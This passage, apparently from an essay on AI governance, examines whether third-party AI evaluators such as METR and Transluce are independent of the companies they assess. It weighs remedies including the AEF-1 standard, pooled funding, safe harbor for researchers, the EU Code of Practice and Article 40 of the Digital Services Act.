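Evaluators that decline AI companies' money still face questions about their independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the twelve organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside evaluation and includes METR and Transluce. Bak-Coleman argues that all but a few belong to one network, in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, those charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between all three. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and has long worried about AI.

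Bak-Coleman names Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, was its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also names Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, another organization in the field, and previously worked as an adviser at OpenAI and as AI program director at Longview Philanthropy. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity funded by their investors paid for the inspectors.

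In September, Gyges had made a more personal version of the complaint, based on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, which also hosts some company staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside by that standard.

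The evaluators had set out their position before Bak-Coleman wrote, but it only partly answers him. METR tells staff to write down possible conflicts of interest in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading them. Transluce has a public independence policy. In their September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum and its co-signatories ruled out company ownership, other significant business with the company, and payment that depends on the findings. Those conditions don't cover a donor who also owns shares in an AI company.

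Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold their shares. He says that would miss his point, which is about the structure and how legitimate it looks. I think he is right that the public is entitled to care about appearances. But we can't tell from a map of connections whether the ties change findings, because the map would look the same if every evaluator were honest.

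The published findings count somewhat against the idea that these groups protect the companies. METR concluded that Anthropic's public report had understated its acceleration, and Apollo has complained about OpenAI's limits. The findings give less reassurance that the groups choose their subjects independently. People who share donors and friends may also share a view of which dangers matter, for example that AI escaping human control deserves more attention than discrimination or fraud. Such a group could criticize every company and still not study the risks it considers less important.

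Replacing the donors would be difficult. Without philanthropic money, most of these groups would need funding from the companies or a government, and company money would clearly be worse. More varied funders and some evaluators from outside the network would help. The Forum's letter calls for several evaluators with different viewpoints at each company, and for evaluators to say where they disagree.

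Cotra wants the evidence about risk made public, because nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgment. Publication would also make these ties matter less, since readers could check METR's reasoning against the transcripts and test results. Anthropic's redactions show the limit of this approach, because evidence that would settle an argument about dangerous progress may also help a competitor make more of that progress.

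### The evaluators' own standard

Each proposed remedy removes a different part of the dependence.

| Remedy | What it takes out of the company's hands | What stays with the company |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 standard and September letter | Nothing, unless the company agrees | Whether to comply |
| Pooled or public funding | The evaluator's income | Access, and perhaps the choice of evaluator |
| Safe harbor | Lawsuits and account bans over good-faith research | All privileged access |
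| EU Code of Practice | Retaliation for testing or publishing | The choice of outside evaluators |
| Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | The vetting of researchers | Objections on grounds such as trade secrets |

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. The Forum also lists METR's Frontier Risk Report and SecureBio as early adopters. A common format would let readers compare assessments without having to interpret the contract behind each one.

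The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further, calling for evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, private conversations with staff, direct communication with the company's board, protection from retaliation, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Companies could redact only temporarily, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. More than 100 people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

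None of the published arrangements meets all of these conditions. OpenAI's right to request removal of "other non-public information" is far broader than the letter would permit. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on September 18, the day the letter came out, and Accenture's other business with Anthropic plainly conflicts with the first condition. METR's embedded team comes closest to meeting the conditions, according to Anthropic's description of it.

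Several signatories lead organizations that would get more access and money if companies accepted the conditions. That is a reason to scrutinize the access condition, which is the expensive one for companies, but not much of a reason to doubt the others. A time limit on redactions, for instance, would help METR's readers a lot without improving its finances.

### Who could pay instead

Anthropic and its critics agree that evaluators shouldn't depend on money from the company they evaluate. A pooled fund would work much as it did in Gujarat. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, an independent board would have $100 million a year to distribute, well above METR's recent fundraising.

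The Alignment Project is a partial precedent for pooled funding. It combines OpenAI's money with money from governments and charities, and company staff don't choose the grantees alone. But it funds research, not audits of its donors, so nobody has tested how companies would react if the pool paid for a report that embarrassed one of them. That company could leave the pool the following year. Preventing this by making payments compulsory would require a law.

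Suppose $200,000 of the $500,000 in the earlier example comes from the company as fees. Paying that part from a pool lowers the one-year cost of publishing from $150,000 to $90,000. The remaining $90,000 comes from access, which pooled money can't replace. A fixed three-year term would lower the cost more while it lasted, because the company couldn't end the arrangement after one unfavorable report.

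### Safe harbor

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a cheaper measure in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow ordinary rules for disclosing weaknesses, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. To make this practical, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or have an independent party review suspensions.

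AI companies could offer safe harbor now by promising not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for safety research. The main objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Vetting by universities mostly addresses this, but it excludes people with no institution. Safe harbor protects the students and small nonprofits who can least afford a lawyer. It doesn't help evaluators who need an unreleased model, because the company can still refuse them access.

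### Access by right

European law comes closer to removing the company's discretion. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe to ones already assessed are exempt. Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing, as long as evaluators follow rules such as not misusing user data.

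This combines a safe harbor and a form of privileged access in one document, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed but Meta has not. Each company still picks the evaluators, using criteria it writes and publishes. Choosing different evaluators next year probably wouldn't count as retaliation, so the gap between *p* and *q* would remain.

The AI Act itself lets the European Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it, and fine a developer that refuses access. Because the Commission appoints these experts, they have no reason to please the developer. But they would be working for a regulator and answering its questions.

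Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, is a better model for researchers who want to pursue their own questions. A researcher applies to a national regulator for data from a very large platform or search engine. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the funding and can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves, the platform has to provide the data. It has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

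A researcher who embarrasses the platform has the same chance of being approved the next year as before. In the formula, *p* equals *q*, so the loss from publishing is zero, whatever the access is worth.

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, but the detailed rules for requesting non-public data took effect only three years later. The Commission has begun enforcing the simpler duty to let researchers use public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

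Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines, so it would cover a chatbot only to the extent that regulators treat part of it as one of these. It also provides data, but an assessor of a training run needs model checkpoints, computing power and someone to explain the files. A law could require a company to provide the checkpoints and computing power. It would be much harder to require an engineer to be helpful, so the frank conversations that Korbak's job involved will probably still depend on the company.
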